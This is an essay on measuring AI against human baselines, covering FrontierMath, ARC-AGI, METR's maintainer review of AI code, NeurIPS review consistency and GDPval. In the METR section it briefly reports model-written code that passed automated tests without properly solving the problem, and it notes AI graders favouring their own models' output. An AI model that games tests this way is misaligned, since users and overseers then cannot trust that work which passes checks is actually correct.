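Suppose three experts and a system attempt the same 100 tasks. The evaluator accepts 60, 70 and 80 solutions from the three experts and 84 from the system. For 95 of the tasks, the evaluator accepts a solution from at least one of the three experts. A fourth expert, whom the experimenters never recruited, would have had 90 solutions accepted.

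| Baseline | Acceptance rate | Acceptance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three experts | 70% | 1.20 |
| Best of the three | 80% | 1.05 |
| Best human anywhere | at least 90% | at most 0.93 |
| The three experts combined | 95% | 0.88 |

The system is better than the average expert and the best expert tested. It isn't better than every human, or than the three experts' pooled successes. People use "superhuman" to mean better than any one of these four baselines, often without saying which.

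An average depends on who is in the pool. If the experimenters add two students with acceptance rates of 30%, the average falls to 54% and the ratio rises to 1.56.

Using the best expert as the baseline sets a higher bar, but part of the difference is luck. Suppose ten equally good experts, each with a true acceptance rate of 70%, attempt 20 tasks each. The top score among them will be about 85% on average, so a system exactly as good as all ten would seem worse than the best expert. Experimenters can avoid this by using one set of tasks to choose the expert and another to compare that expert with the system.

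Nobody can test a system against every human, and beating the best one may not be an adequate substitute. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, asks what we should conclude about a chess program that could beat a world champion and still lose to an amateur. Similarly, in an acceptance test, a system could beat the best specialist overall but do worse than a generalist on one kind of task.

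"Combined" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the experts' majority vote or the best of their answers. If three experts are each right on 70% of questions and their mistakes are unrelated, at least two of them are right on 78% of questions and at least one is right on 97%. A system that is right 75% of the time would beat each expert but lose to their majority vote. Real experts have similar training and tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain from combining them is usually smaller. The 97% is only useful to a client if someone can tell which of the three answers is right, which is often possible in mathematics but much harder with legal advice.

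### Who the humans have been

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, reviewed 113 human baselines from tests of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between humans and AI robustly. They used research on measurement theory and AI evaluation to develop a framework for assessing baselines, which they published as a reporting checklist.

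*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what AI developers should report when they test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It cites Wei's team for much of its advice on baselines. Under this standard, a report that uses a human baseline must at least give the number of participants, their qualifications, the time they had and the resources they could use. For full marks, it must also explain how the researchers recruited and motivated the participants, and how long the participants actually spent on a typical question.

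Under the standard, a report should state an expert's specific field because expertise can be narrow. In a fictional sample report by McCaslin and colleagues, microbiologists average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens and 58.3% on questions about delivery. An AI model that scored 65% on both would do worse than these experts on modification and better on delivery.

An earlier critique, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023), examined tests of language understanding. Its main example was SuperGLUE, a set of ten tasks with published human scores. By then the best programs beat those scores on six of the ten tasks.

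On almost every task, the programs answered the whole test and the humans only a sample. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the humans answered 100 questions, or 3% of the test. They scored 89.0% and the best program 92.4%. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the human score runs from about 83% to 95%, so the program's lead could have been due to chance.

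The human scores also measured different things on different tasks. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the score of 93.6% came from a majority vote of five people who had all passed a qualifying round. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the score of 80% was an average of individual scores. The leaderboard listed both the committee's score and the typical person's score as the human baseline. In SQuAD 1.1, a separate reading test, the researchers took one worker's answer as the human prediction and checked it against other workers' answers. Declerck and colleagues think this probably understated how well people can do.

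Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour on the tasks where the researchers disclosed it. It was lowest on a news-reading task where the programs had a clear lead, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay was one reason for that lead. They did not test this with an experiment, and the tasks differ in many other ways.

Errors in the answer key can lower people's scores more than programs' scores. One reading question asked what causes changes in an object's motion. The key marked "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect, so anyone who answered consistently had to get one of them wrong. A program that has learned such quirks in training can still give the expected answer.

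Declerck and colleagues found no real evidence of superhuman language understanding, but said the same evidence couldn't show that humans were still better. They wrote about specialised programs that are now well out of date, so their conclusion has little bearing on current models. Their recommendation that researchers publish each person's answers is still good, because readers could then calculate the average, best and worst human scores.

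### Eight teams of mathematicians

In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI ran a contest to find a human baseline for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The participants were about forty exceptional undergraduates and people with advanced training in a field. They worked in eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI. Epoch gave the same problems to OpenAI's o4-mini at its medium reasoning setting.

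o4-mini solved 5 of the 23 problems, or 22%. The ratio of its score to the human one depends on which humans you count:

| Human baseline | Score | o4-mini's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest team | 13% | 1.67 |
| Average team | 19% | 1.14 |
| Best team | 26% | 0.83 |
| Any of the eight teams | 35% | 0.63 |

These differences are small in practice. The best team solved one more problem than o4-mini, and the eight teams combined solved three more. At least one team solved every problem that o4-mini solved.

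Epoch considers the average team score too low because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects. It considers the combined score too high because the humans get eight tries at each problem and the model gets one. Epoch estimates human performance on the contest problems at roughly 20% to 30%. Both scores come from teams, so the contest doesn't show how well one mathematician would have done alone.

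Epoch then estimated what the teams would have scored on the full benchmark, which had a different mix of difficulty. Reweighting the results raised the average team to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. But the same method gave o4-mini about 37%, when it had actually scored 19% on the full benchmark. The adjustment therefore seems unreliable, as Epoch acknowledges. Comparing the model's actual 19% with the humans' adjusted 30% makes the humans look much better than they did on the problems both sides attempted.

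The contest was also short. A team of four had 18 person-hours for 23 problems, or about 47 person-minutes per problem, and a team of five had just under one person-hour per problem. Epoch AI says elsewhere that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours. The teams might have done much better over a week.

Later models have far surpassed this result. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. The scores aren't directly comparable, because Tier 4's problems differ from the contest's 23 and Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the whole collection in June 2026. Even so, the choice between the average team and the best team is unlikely to matter for a model at that level. The choice matters most while a system's ability is within the human range, which is also when people argue most about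 whether it is superhuman.

### The 100% human score on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of one grid changing into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. At the launch in March 2025, ARC Prize published a table that listed a panel of "at least 2 humans" at 100% and the average human at 60%. No AI system in the table scored above 4%.

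The panel score is 100% because ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two people had solved within two attempts. Any set of tasks chosen this way would have the same panel score, however badly individuals did. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), ARC Prize's web summary of its research, reports that about nine or ten people tried each task on average. With ten people, a task that only one person in five can solve has a 62% chance of being kept.

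*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and individually scored 97% and 98%. The panel figure of 100% on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't mean that any one person scored 100%.

The technical paper, by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), confirms that at least two members of the public solved every task in the final benchmark. But it describes a slightly looser screening rule, under which a task could go forward if two people had solved at least one of its grids. About a third of the tasks they tested had more than one grid to complete.

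The paper also has three averages, none of which is the 60% from the launch:

| Average | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 62% | All 13,405 attempts at individual grids, including tasks that ARC Prize later dropped |
| 66% | Attempted grids across all human evaluations |
| 75% | Attempts grouped by task, after selection |

The launch table's 60% is the fairest figure to compare with official AI scores because ARC Prize reports both for the semi-private tasks, a partly hidden set. The 75% may be higher because it includes the public training tasks, where ARC Prize put the puzzles that most people solved easily.

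The two human scores led to different answers about when AI had caught up. In November 2025, the start-up Poetiq claimed to have passed the 60% average. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported the claim and noted that the score came from the public tasks, which AI models may have seen in training. In December, Poetiq reported 75% on the public tasks with a newer model, and a caption in the same article calls this the first time a system had beaten the average human. But when ARC Prize announced its 2025 results, the best score it had verified was still below the 60% average, at 54% for a Poetiq system built on Gemini 3 Pro.

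A reader could say that AI passed the human baseline in November, that it passed in December, or that nobody had yet verified it. If the 100% panel is the human level, AI was still far behind.

ARC Prize has good reason to publish the 100% figure, because if at least two people have solved a task, an AI system's failure on it probably isn't due to a broken puzzle. But the figure is a poor measure of human ability because it combines different people's successes. A fair comparison would also let the AI side combine several models, or several runs of one model. The 60% average comes from members of the public, so beating it shows only that a system is better than a typical paid volunteer.

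ARC-AGI-3 has the same gap between what people can do collectively and individually. ARC Prize describes its games as 100% solvable by humans because at least two people finished each one. On the 25 public games, players finished the game in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%). Everyone who tried one of the games finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished another.

### Time, pay and second chances

The expert's working conditions can affect the ratio as much as the choice of expert. Suppose the evaluator accepts 75% of a system's solutions. An expert who has ten minutes per task and no reference books has an acceptance rate of 50%, so the ratio is 1.50. With an hour per task, the same expert reaches 65% and the ratio is 1.15. With the usual reference books as well, the expert reaches 72% and the ratio is 1.04. If the expert can also reread and correct each solution the next morning, the rate is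 80% and the ratio is 0.94.

The system behaved the same way in all of these cases. A weak baseline also raises the highest possible ratio, 1/p_E, which is 2 for the hurried expert and 1.25 for the one who could revise.

A short time limit tends to favour the system. o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes on each FrontierMath problem, while the contestants who answered a survey afterwards had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite one. Epoch AI points to research on machine-learning tasks in which AI performance levelled off after a while but people kept improving. If that holds for the work being tested, the system could win a one-hour comparison and lose a one-week one, so it would be better to report results for more than one time limit.

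Paying participants can lower measured human performance as well as raise it. ARC Prize gave its ARC-AGI-2 participants $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each task they solved. The payment per task gave them a reason to try hard, but also a reason to abandon a difficult puzzle quickly and look for an easier one. Chollet and colleagues counted any task that a participant viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt. Someone who looked briefly at a puzzle and moved on would therefore have lowered the human average, although they might have solved it with more time or a different incentive. Most participants went through the tasks in order, as instructed, so it isn't clear how often this happened.

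Humans and AI systems rarely get equal practice before a test. For six of the SuperGLUE tasks, the human workers saw 30 practice examples per task, while developers had trained the leading programs specifically on these tests. The number of attempts can also differ, though ARC-AGI-2 allows two for both humans and AI. An expert who gets 70% of answers right on the first attempt and fixes half the failures on a second would reach 85%. A system that scores 80% would beat the expert's first answers but not the final ones.

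A physician without the colleagues and references they normally consult is a weaker baseline than the same physician at work. An AI model's performance similarly depends on the software around it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with software tailored to it, and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. Giving the expert every possible aid but running the model with the standard software would bias the comparison against the model, whereas the usual mistake biases it in the model's favor.

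McCaslin and colleagues warn that researchers who don't get the best performance from their human participants may set the baseline too low. In their field, this makes a model look more dangerous than it is. The same error benefits a company selling an AI product by making the product look better than it is.

### Equal conditions can be unrealistic

The obvious remedy is to give both solvers the same information, time and tools. ARC Prize tried to equalize the information when it tested humans and AI systems on ARC-AGI-3. It told them which actions were available but not how to play, and it didn't tell either group that this was an ARC test.

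Giving the human and the software the same conditions works well for a short puzzle that is new to everyone. For professional work, it can produce a test unlike the actual job. Suppose an insurer wants to know whether software should assess its claims. A human assessor normally takes an hour, phones the customer and asks a colleague about odd cases. The software takes a minute and has the full claims database. The experimenters could give each of them ten minutes, the same documents and no telephone, but the insurer would never use either one under those conditions.

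Burden argues that the point of an evaluation is to predict how a system will perform later, and asks whether laboratory results carry over to the real world. The same question applies to the baseline expert, whose acceptance rate on a matched test may poorly predict their performance in ordinary work. The ratio between the system's rate and the expert's may be no better a predictor.

Experimenters can't match every condition. They can disconnect a model from the internet, but it keeps what it learned from the internet in training. To offset the model's wider knowledge in the FrontierMath contest, Epoch AI chose problems that needed less background or suited the participants' fields, accepting that this gave the humans some advantage. This choice makes sense if the aim is to compare reasoning. But someone who just wants a problem solved also benefits from the model's knowledge, and the contest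 understated that benefit.

The purpose of the comparison should therefore decide the conditions. If the claim is that a system reasons better than an expert, the experimenters should match whatever conditions they can and tell readers which ones they couldn't. If the question is whether to use the system instead of the expert, both should work as they normally would, and the report should give time and cost alongside the acceptance rates. ARC Prize lists costs of $17 per ARC-AGI-2 task for its human panel, largely because of the attendance fee, and $30 for the Poetiq system that scored 54%.

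When experimenters can run both kinds of test, they can learn from a difference in the results. If the insurer's software beats the assessor when both have ten minutes but loses when the assessor has the usual hour and telephone, its advantage is speed. The software might be useful for sorting claims on a busy day, but the insurer would have little reason to let it make the final decisions.

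## Maintainers' review of AI and human code

In March 2026, METR published a study that applied an acceptance ratio to real software. The researchers asked how many AI-written code changes that pass a benchmark's automated tests would also satisfy the project's maintainers, the developers who decide which proposed changes (pull requests) to merge into the code. METR lists the study among its *Notes*, which it calls rough research updates.

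The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. An AI agent gets an issue and the project's code, writes a change, and succeeds if the changed code passes a set of tests. The Decoder names the researchers as Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush. They had four active maintainers review 296 changes written by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the maintainers were from scikit-learn, one was from Sphinx and one was from pytest.

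The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. METR told them that some of the changes came from people, but not which ones. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, much as they would in ordinary work. The projects' usual automated checks weren't running, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed tests. It also asked them not to penalise a change for lacking tests of its own, which favoured the models.

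The maintainers accepted 32 of the 47 human changes (68%), even though their own projects had already merged all 47.

### Dividing by the human rate

METR treated the 68% as a measure of noise in the maintainers' decisions and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, then

adjusted score = 34% / 68% = 50%

This is the acceptance ratio, p_S/p_E, written as a percentage.

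METR's main result was the gap between the automated tests and the maintainers. On average, the models' pass rate on the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than their acceptance rate with the maintainers. After the division, the gap was 24.2 points. Together, the two gaps imply these averages:

| | Passed the tests | Maintainers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before division | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
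| After division | 58% | 33% | 24.2 points |

The test score doesn't change because every human change passed the tests, so METR divides that score by 100%.

The division makes the result sound less bad. The maintainers rejected about 60% of the AI changes that had passed the tests, but the shortfall after the division is about 42%. METR summarised this as roughly half. LeadDev, a trade publication, reported that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds, depending on the model, which matches the figures before the division.

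METR counted most of the changes that failed the tests as rejected without having maintainers review them. To check this assumption, it had maintainers look at 31 failed changes covering 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid change for only one issue. METR didn't choose the 31 at random, but correcting for the error rate it found made little difference.

METR also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR seems to have used the maintainers' raw verdicts, without dividing by 68%. If so, part of the sevenfold drop reflects strictness that the maintainers also applied to human code.

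### What the maintainers objected to

A maintainer who rejected a change had to say whether the main reason was that it didn't fix the reported problem, that it broke other code, or that it worked but fell short on quality, for example by being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions.

The reasons maintainers rejected changes varied from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed the tests without properly solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 had barely more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were only about code quality, where the earlier model had failed the tests. The acceptance rate alone would not show that improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, and GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than the Anthropic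 models.

METR tried a looser cutoff to check whether fussiness about style explained the low acceptance rates. The maintainers had also estimated each change's progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. Under the looser cutoff, METR counted a change as a success if it had passed the tests and the maintainer rated its progress above 80%. About 85% of the human changes met this standard.

METR describes the results under the more lenient rule as very similar, with adjusted scores still roughly half of what the tests suggested. The gap before division was 23.8 points, so the models' average success rate was about 34%. Dividing by 85% gives an acceptance ratio of 0.40 and a gap of about 18 points, compared with 0.33 and 24 points under the original rule. Leniency helped the models somewhat, as the threshold model would predict for the weaker solver, but most of the gap remained.

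The maintainers had accepted 32 of the 47 human changes, but about 40 met the looser cutoff, so at least eight of the 15 rejected changes were close to acceptable.

### How reliable is the 68%?

METR's confidence intervals treat the 68% as exact, but it comes from only 47 verdicts. The 95% interval for 32 acceptances out of 47 runs from about 54% to 80%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted could then have an adjusted score from 43% to 63%, even if the 34% were exact. If the 34% comes from 95 tasks, as in METR's sample, the usual interval for a ratio widens to about 36% to 70%.

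The main finding holds despite uncertainty in the human baseline. METR gives the 24.2-point gap a standard error of 2.7 points, and including the baseline's uncertainty raises that to about 4.3. The interval becomes roughly 16 to 33 points instead of 19 to 29, which is still well above zero. Comparisons between models are even less affected, because METR divides every model's rate by the same 68%. If the true figure were 80%, all the adjusted scores would fall by the same proportion and their order would stay the same.

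Even with a bigger sample, dividing by the 68% would give the true share of mergeable AI changes only if every human change was mergeable and the maintainers never accepted a bad change. If they wrongly accept 10% of bad changes, the corrected share for the model in the example is (34 − 10)/(68 − 10), or 41%, rather than 50%. Some of the human changes may also not have been mergeable, since a project's standards can rise after it merges something.

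The noise may also affect human and AI code differently. Developers often revise a change until it is just good enough, which would leave many merged changes near the threshold for acceptance, where a second reviewer could easily reject them. An AI change that doesn't fix the bug isn't near that threshold, so dividing by 68% corrects for noise that didn't cause its rejection.

The four maintainers are a small sample too. Sphinx and pytest had one each, so a difference between those projects could be a difference between two people. After the division, the gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The models may have written worse code for pytest, or its maintainer may have been stricter.

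Several models had attempted each issue, so the maintainers saw the same issues repeatedly. METR spread the repeats over several rounds of review and checked whether verdicts changed from one round to the next. Acceptance rose by an estimated 1.6 percentage points per round, but the 95% interval runs from about −6 to 9, so the check rules out only a large effect.

### Could the maintainers tell which code was human?

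METR doesn't claim the blinding was perfect. A maintainer might have remembered a merged change, or recognised AI code by its style and typical mistakes. Remembering a change would probably raise the human acceptance rate, because few people like to reject code their own project has approved. That would lower the acceptance ratio, as would any prejudice against code that looked AI-written.

Some maintainers distrust AI code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) describes maintainers who refused on principle to review AI-written changes, and others whose only stated reason for marking a change as slop was that it looked AI-generated. But it studies changes that annoyed maintainers enough for them to label them slop, so it doesn't show how common these attitudes are.

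*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which reviewers rated how willing they would be to accept a revision without further explanation, given that it had passed its automated checks. For all eight kinds of change, more reviewers rated the AI version lower than rated the human version lower. The split was 81 to 39 for added tests and 146 to 21 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). These figures probably overstate the prejudice against AI code, because the AI question always came second and asked specifically about explanation from a human. The respondents also knew which version was AI-written, while METR's maintainers could only guess.

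### One draft against a finished change

METR says it isn't comparing AI with humans under equal conditions. Each model got one attempt at a change and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their drafts after hearing what the maintainers dislike.

The human sample also includes only successes, because SWE-bench Verified takes its human solutions from changes that projects merged. It leaves out every human attempt that a maintainer refused or an author abandoned. The acceptance rate of human first drafts would be a fairer baseline. If that rate were 45%, a model at 34% would have an acceptance ratio of 0.76 instead of 0.50.

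Maintainers merge much more of agents' work when it can be revised after submission. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on 25,264 agent-written pull requests from May to July 2025, which Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou sorted by who had reviewed and edited them. Projects merged about 81% of those that one person handled and 80% of those that several people handled. But usually a single developer read the agent's code, fixed any problems and merged it, so these rates partly measure the developer's own work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an earlier study in which projects merged most of Claude Code's pull requests, nearly half of them only after a human had revised them.

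Data from live projects doesn't settle whether maintainers accept AI or human changes more often. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) lists several studies with lower acceptance rates for AI agents and one with higher rates for Claude and Codex. Much of this research uses the same dataset, and the results vary with the agents, projects and cutoffs chosen. Acceptance also depends on who submits the change. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a 2014 analysis of 659,501 pull requests in which an author's past dealings with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised acceptance more than including tests did. METR's unsigned review removes most of that advantage, so it is worth taking seriously despite its small size.

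### What happens when a second committee reviews accepted papers

Conference papers that had already passed review have been accepted at even lower rates than 68% when reviewed again. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice sent a random tenth of its submissions to two separate committees to measure how often they agreed.

In 2014, according to Lawrence (2021), in *A Retrospective on the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, the conference had 1,678 submissions, of which 170 went to both committees. Four of these dropped out before review. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) gives the results for the other 166:

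| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The first committee accepted 43 papers, of which the second rejected 21. The second committee accepted 44, of which the first rejected 22.

The 2021 experiment was larger and had almost the same result. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. If both had chosen at random while accepting the same share, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The committees didn't know about the experiment, so they had no reason to review more carefully than usual.

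| | Share accepted on second review |
|---|---|
| Human code changes (METR) | 68% |
| NeurIPS papers, 2014 | about 50% |
| NeurIPS papers, 2021 | 49% |

METR's maintainers look fairly consistent compared with the NeurIPS committees, though the maintainers had an easier job. The committees accepted fewer than a quarter of the duplicated papers in 2021, so a decent paper could lose out to better ones, while a software project has no fixed number of changes it can accept. METR's maintainers also saw code that had already been through review, whereas the NeurIPS committees judged the same draft independently.

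Many of the NeurIPS disagreements were about borderline papers. When the organisers asked senior reviewers about papers that had split the committees, 48% of the answers were that the paper could have gone either way. Some authors also wrote detailed replies only to the committee that seemed more favourable, which may have widened the split. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, attribute half of the variation in the 2014 reviewers' quality scores to subjective opinion. Among accepted papers, they found no correlation between those scores and later citations.

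Review committees disagreed more when they had to be more selective. In 2021, two NeurIPS committees picked 29 and 25 papers for talks from those they both reviewed, but agreed on only three. If NeurIPS had accepted only papers of that standard, a second committee would have accepted about 11% of the first one's choices. A human baseline like METR's could therefore be much lower for a very selective project, even if the human code there were better.

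The NeurIPS figures also show why a model's adjusted score doesn't compare it with the average human contributor. In 2021, the committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers. Dividing that by the 49% acceptance rate for previously accepted papers, as METR does with code, gives 46%, so the average human submission to NeurIPS would score well below 100% on METR's scale.

Unlike the NeurIPS experiment, METR's study also didn't measure how often reviewers accept work that was rejected in another review. In 2021, a paper rejected by one NeurIPS committee had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 49% for a paper the first committee accepted, so the committees were not choosing at random. METR could have made the same check by including human changes that the projects had originally refused. If the maintainers accepted 60% of those, their 68% acceptance rate for merged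 changes would mean very little, but if they accepted only 10%, the 68% would be a much better yardstick.

### Replies, and newer models

METR's study came out about two weeks after OpenAI argued that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a good measure of leading models. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells tools for coding agents, treats the study and OpenAI's argument as part of one pattern. OpenAI cited flawed tests and contamination, meaning that models may have seen the tasks in training. Both problems could also affect METR's results. If the tests reject some correct changes, METR was wrong to count those as failures. If a model had memorised the merged human solution, its code would look better to maintainers than code it wrote for a new issue.

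METR estimated that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but called this weak evidence. One reader refitted the acceptance rates, found that a flat line predicted them slightly better than a rising one (an error score of 0.0100 against 0.0129), and concluded that language models hadn't improved at programming for over a year. Five models are far too few for that conclusion. Three of them were mid-range Sonnet models, and maintainers reviewed only 30 test-passing changes from the oldest model and 63 from the newest. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference in trend fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is too imprecise to show whether the acceptance rate or the test score was rising faster.

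METR's list of notes, which runs to mid-November 2026, includes no repeat of the study with models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The closest later work comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) cite METR's findings as a reason for building a benchmark around what maintainers would merge. More than 20 maintainers wrote the acceptance rules and 150 tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. A change that breaks any rule classed as a blocker scores zero. The other rules affect the score but wouldn't stop a merge.

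The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Since each set contains the next, the scores imply roughly 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and 55% on the middle 50. The 13.4% figure gets the most attention, but it depends as much on how the company chose the 50 tasks as on the model.

The blockers can be very specific. One task was to route all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but the change failed because a later edit to the function could have separated the first line from the rest. A maintainer might well object to that in a real review, though others might merge the change and fix it later.

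FrontierCode doesn't replace METR's human baseline. Automated tests and an AI grader apply the maintainers' rules, so no maintainer reads each change and decides whether to merge it. The task authors wrote sample solutions aimed at scores from 0 to 100%, which shows a person who knows the rules can meet them. But Lu and colleagues report no scores for developers who saw only the task description, as the models did, so nobody can calculate an acceptance ratio from their results.

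## Comparing AI work directly with an expert's

Instead of judging each piece of work separately, an evaluator can look at the system's and the expert's work on the same task side by side, then pick the better one or call a tie. The share of comparisons that the system wins is its win rate. If w, t and l are the shares of wins, ties and losses, and a tie counts as half a win, then

score = w + t/2

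Parity is a score of 50%, which means that wins and losses are equal.

In this design, the evaluator doesn't have to decide how good is good enough. In the earlier model where the system's work is half a standard deviation better than the expert's, the acceptance ratio depends heavily on the evaluator's threshold. But an evaluator who compared random pairs would prefer the system's work about 64% of the time, whatever their threshold. Personal taste still matters, because one evaluator may care most about accuracy and another about layout.

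### How GDPval works

OpenAI used this design for GDPval, a test of AI models on professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and film editors. The researchers began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each sector.

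Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. Each writer based a request on their own work, usually attached reference files, and produced the finished brief, spreadsheet or drawing. Experts then reviewed each task about five times on average. The writer's finished work is the human baseline, so each task has only one baseline expert. That expert may have an advantage because they wrote the request and know exactly what they meant by it.

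The published results cover 220 of the tasks, which took an expert about seven hours each on average. Other professionals from the same occupation read the request and reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each model attempted each task three times and three evaluators judged each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so testing one model could take around 2,000 hours of professional time.

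The researchers removed model names from the filenames but didn't change the style or content of the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Some evaluators may therefore have guessed which work came from a model.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results. Its work won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons, which is below parity even with ties counted as wins. The shortfall is small enough that it could be due to chance. The nine comparisons for each task all involve the same human work, so they aren't independent. If all nine always had the same result, the 95% interval for the 47.6% would run from about 41% to 54%.

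### How often the evaluators agreed

To measure agreement, Patwardhan's team scored each verdict as 1 if the evaluator preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the expert's and 0.5 for a tie. For two verdicts H₁ and H₂ on the same work,

agreement = average of (1 − |H₁ − H₂|)

Agreement between two graders counts as 0 if they have opposite preferences and 0.5 if only one of them calls a tie. By this measure, human evaluators agreed with one another 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader, built on GPT-5, agreed with them 66%.

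These figures are less impressive than they look, because two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. A grader that called every comparison a tie would get 60% if the humans called a fifth of them ties. The automated grader's agreement with humans exceeded 50% by about three-quarters as much as humans' agreement with one another did.

Disagreement between evaluators also pulls win rates towards 50%. Suppose one piece of work is always really better, and each evaluator independently picks it 82% of the time. Two evaluators would then agree about 71% of the time, as in GDPval. A system whose work is better on 20% of tasks would win 31% of its comparisons, because evaluators would wrongly prefer its work on some of the other tasks. A system at parity would still win 50%. As with acceptance rates, such errors shrink a lead but don't reverse it unless they favour one side.

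Patwardhan and colleagues found that the automated grader matched human evaluators less well on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which they link to AI evaluators' known preference for their own output. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't grade them reliably, for example because it had no internet access. OpenAI said in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) that the grader wasn't yet reliable enough to replace experts.

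People agree much more when they judge specific requirements. *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, applies the same agreement measure to pass-or-fail criteria. Human raters agreed with one another on 99.8% of verdicts, and the AI grader agreed with them on 96.2%. But people can agree perfectly on whether work meets a checklist that leaves out something important. The MYCIN trial also showed that people can disagree on pass-or-fail questions.

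### Ties can make parity sound like a lead

A system that wins 40% of comparisons with an expert, ties 20% and loses 40% is exactly at parity. Its developer could truthfully report that its work was "as good as or better than the expert's 60% of the time", but the same would be true of the expert's work compared with the system's.

If a developer counts wins and ties together, parity is 50% plus half the share of ties. A reader who sees only the combined figure can't calculate parity.

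In December 2025, OpenAI published enough detail to separate the ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives three figures for each model and attributes the headline result to expert human judges. The shares of ties and losses and the even split in this table follow from those figures:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| Ties | 3.3% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
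| Losses | 61.2% | 29.1% | 25.9% |
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Score with ties split evenly | 37.2% | 60.4% | 67.1% |
| OpenAI's figure with no ties | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

OpenAI used the 70.9% to support its claim that GPT-5.2 Thinking was its first model to perform "at or above a human expert level". The model won slightly less than half of its comparisons outright, but it won many more than it lost. The claim therefore holds on average for these tasks, but the margin is smaller than it appears, because a model with that many ties would score 60.6% if it only matched the experts.

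More than half of the 32-point improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking came from ties. Evaluators may have found it harder to choose because the newer model's work was closer in quality to the expert's, or they may have become more willing to call a tie. These totals can't distinguish between the two explanations.

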